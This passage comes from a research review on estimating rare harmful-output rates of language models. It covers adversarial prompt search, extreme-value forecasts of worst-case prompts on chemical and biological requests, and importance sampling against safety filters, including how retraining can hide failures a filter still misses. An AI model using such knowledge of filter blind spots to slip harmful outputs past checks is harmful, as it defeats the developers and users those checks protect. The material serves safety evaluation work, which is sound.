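Multiplying the shares gives 0.000233, or about 1 in 4,300. The run took 3,700 tries, because the 100 best prompts from each stage carried over to the next. The same number of direct samples would have found less than one such answer on average. The advantage grows for rarer events. Estimating a rate of 1 in ten million would take seven stages and about 6,400 tries if each stage kept the top 10%.

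RareTrap needs only a model's answers, so outsiders can use it on commercial systems. In four comparisons with direct sampling, its average estimates fell within the margin of error. Eshra and colleagues make no claim about its accuracy at rates too low to check this way.

Splitting needs a score that rises gradually on the way to a failure. Length is ideal, because a very long answer must first be fairly long. Harm often has no such score. If a model refuses every version of a request except one that contains an odd phrase, a refusal scores no higher when the request is close to that phrase. A grader's harm score could be used, but the search would then favor whatever the grader scores highly, including outputs it wrongly rates as harmful. Small variations can also keep the search near the failures it found first. Yang and colleagues tested another method that moves through outputs by small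 changes, and it found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

The prompts were also unlike ordinary use. RareTrap picks 40 tokens using random numbers and a second model's vocabulary, and Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts sent to Sonnet. Changing the second model changed the estimates by up to a hundredfold. One Nvidia model wrote more than 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of prompts from one source and 0.93% of those from another. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against treating the results as rates in deployment. The results are still useful for comparing models on the same prompts.

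*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to unfinished answers. The method samples only from the original model but regularly shifts effort toward partial outputs that seem more likely to end in the rare event. This avoids training a proposal, but it still depends on recognizing early which outputs are likely to fail.

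### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A developer can also measure the failure rate of each prompt in a small test and predict how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this at Anthropic using extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows. They convert each prompt's failure rate p into a score

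ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and assume that, among the highest scores, the share S(ψ) of prompts that score above ψ follows

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The score to expect from the worst of n prompts is then

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

where a is negative, so the worst score rises with n.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically fails once in a million tries, and the worst in 1,000 fails once in 10,000 tries. The failure rate has risen from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. The formula predicts that it will shrink by a third again with every tenfold increase in prompts, so the worst of 10,000 prompts should fail about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

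The researchers tested this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 requests for each. They based each forecast on 100 to 1,000 requests. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal curve to all the prompts in each test instead of only the worst ten.

| Quantity forecast | Average error, extreme-value method | Average error, log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
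| Failure rate of the worst prompt | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of prompts that fail more often than a set threshold | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one failure, forecast from 1,000 prompts | 20-fold | 300-fold |

Forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while forecasts from the log-normal curve were too low 72% of the time. If the 50-fold average error covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The forecasts are accurate enough to warn a developer that a problem is coming, but far too crude to measure the effect of one round of retraining.

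Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, rather than checking whole answers. That probability can be calculated without generating any text. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled answers and checked whether they contained the key word. Estimates of the worst prompt's failure rate were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, but these rates were high enough to measure with a few hundred samples per prompt. A refusal that mentioned the key word would also have counted as a failure.

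Extrapolation fails if the worst prompts in deployment don't follow the same pattern as the worst ten in the test. Suppose 1 prompt in 50,000 always produces a harmful answer. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 2% chance of including one, so the fitted line will almost certainly not reflect such prompts, but a deployment with 100,000 prompts has an 86% chance of including at least one. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the size of the test. They also assumed that deployment prompts would come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers wouldn't adapt.

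Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts from their importance sampling estimates, and these were accurate on reworded requests they had set aside. But they divided the 7,725 rewordings at random, so nearly every set-aside request had close relatives in the test. The result therefore doesn't show how well such forecasts work on new subjects.

### Estimating the rate again after retraining

Importance sampling can be adapted to a filtered system by counting only the harmful outputs that the filter accepts. For one prompt with unlimited resampling, the residual rate is then

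(1/A) × (1/N) × Σ h(x) × k(x) × g(x)/q(x)

where k(x) is 1 if the filter accepts x and 0 if not, and A is the share of the generator's drafts that the filter accepts. The weights don't depend on the filter. A developer can therefore store the graded samples, run a retrained filter on them, and get a new estimate without grading anything again, as long as the filter didn't train on those samples.

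The proposal saves less sampling as the filter improves. If a tenth of the proposal's outputs are harmful and the filter misses 1% of those, 10,000 samples contain about 10 harmful outputs that the filter misses. If retraining cuts the miss rate to 0.1%, they contain about one. The developer then needs a new proposal that favors outputs the new filter misses, but has few examples to build it from. Yang and colleagues point out that when a method needs examples of a failure to choose its proposal, as Angell's does, collecting them can itself be a rare-event problem.

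Retraining can also make the estimate misleading. In the example with two failure modes, the developer finds about 100 failures from the first mode and none from the second. Suppose they retrain the filter and it now catches every failure from the first mode. When they draw new samples from the same proposal, they will see no failures in 999 runs out of 1,000, because the proposal still rarely produces the second mode. They will then estimate a rate of zero, although the true rate has only halved. A direct sample of 600,000 outputs would have a 95% chance of exposing the error.

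The learned proposals in the math experiments would have a similar problem. Suppose 90% of the samples go to one number that causes most failures, and the other 10% come from the original distribution. If retraining fixes that number, only the 10% can find the remaining failures, so the old proposal needs ten times as many samples as direct sampling. Learning a new proposal might not help much, because the remaining failures may be too scattered. With extrapolation, a developer who retrains on the ten worst prompts removes the points that the forecast uses, and has to draw a new set of prompts to estimate the new tail.

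Wu and Hilton argue that adjusting a model to lower an importance sampling estimate is ordinary adversarial training, because the developer is in effect finding inputs that fail and training on them. The estimate may then fall mainly because the model has learned to handle the inputs that the search can find. Wu and Hilton hope that estimates based on the model's internal activity will offer a different way to lower the rate, since they don't require a failing input. But training against such an estimate could change the internal activity until the estimate's assumptions no longer hold.

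None of these studies retrained a model or filter on the failures it found and then estimated the rate again. Kim and colleagues suggest using the values that cause failures as targets for "surgical" fixes, and Eshra and colleagues propose fixing the failures and measuring the same event again, but neither team tried it. The closest evidence is from Uesato and colleagues' simulated car and humanoid, where failures from earlier in training helped to estimate the final rate. But those systems had improved through ordinary training, without anyone deliberately removing the failures that the predictor learned from. The repeated attacks on Llama give a less encouraging hint, since the loop's own search had almost stopped finding failures while a separate test still found them.

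At moderate rates, checking an importance-sampling estimate by direct sampling would be affordable. A developer could start with a filter that lets through 1 harmful output in 10,000, retrain it until the estimated rate falls to 1 in 100,000, and then measure the rate directly. Measuring it to within about 10% would take ten million outputs. Labeling them would cost roughly $10,000 at the price Hakimi and colleagues paid for GPT-5.2, plus the cost of having people recheck the flagged outputs.
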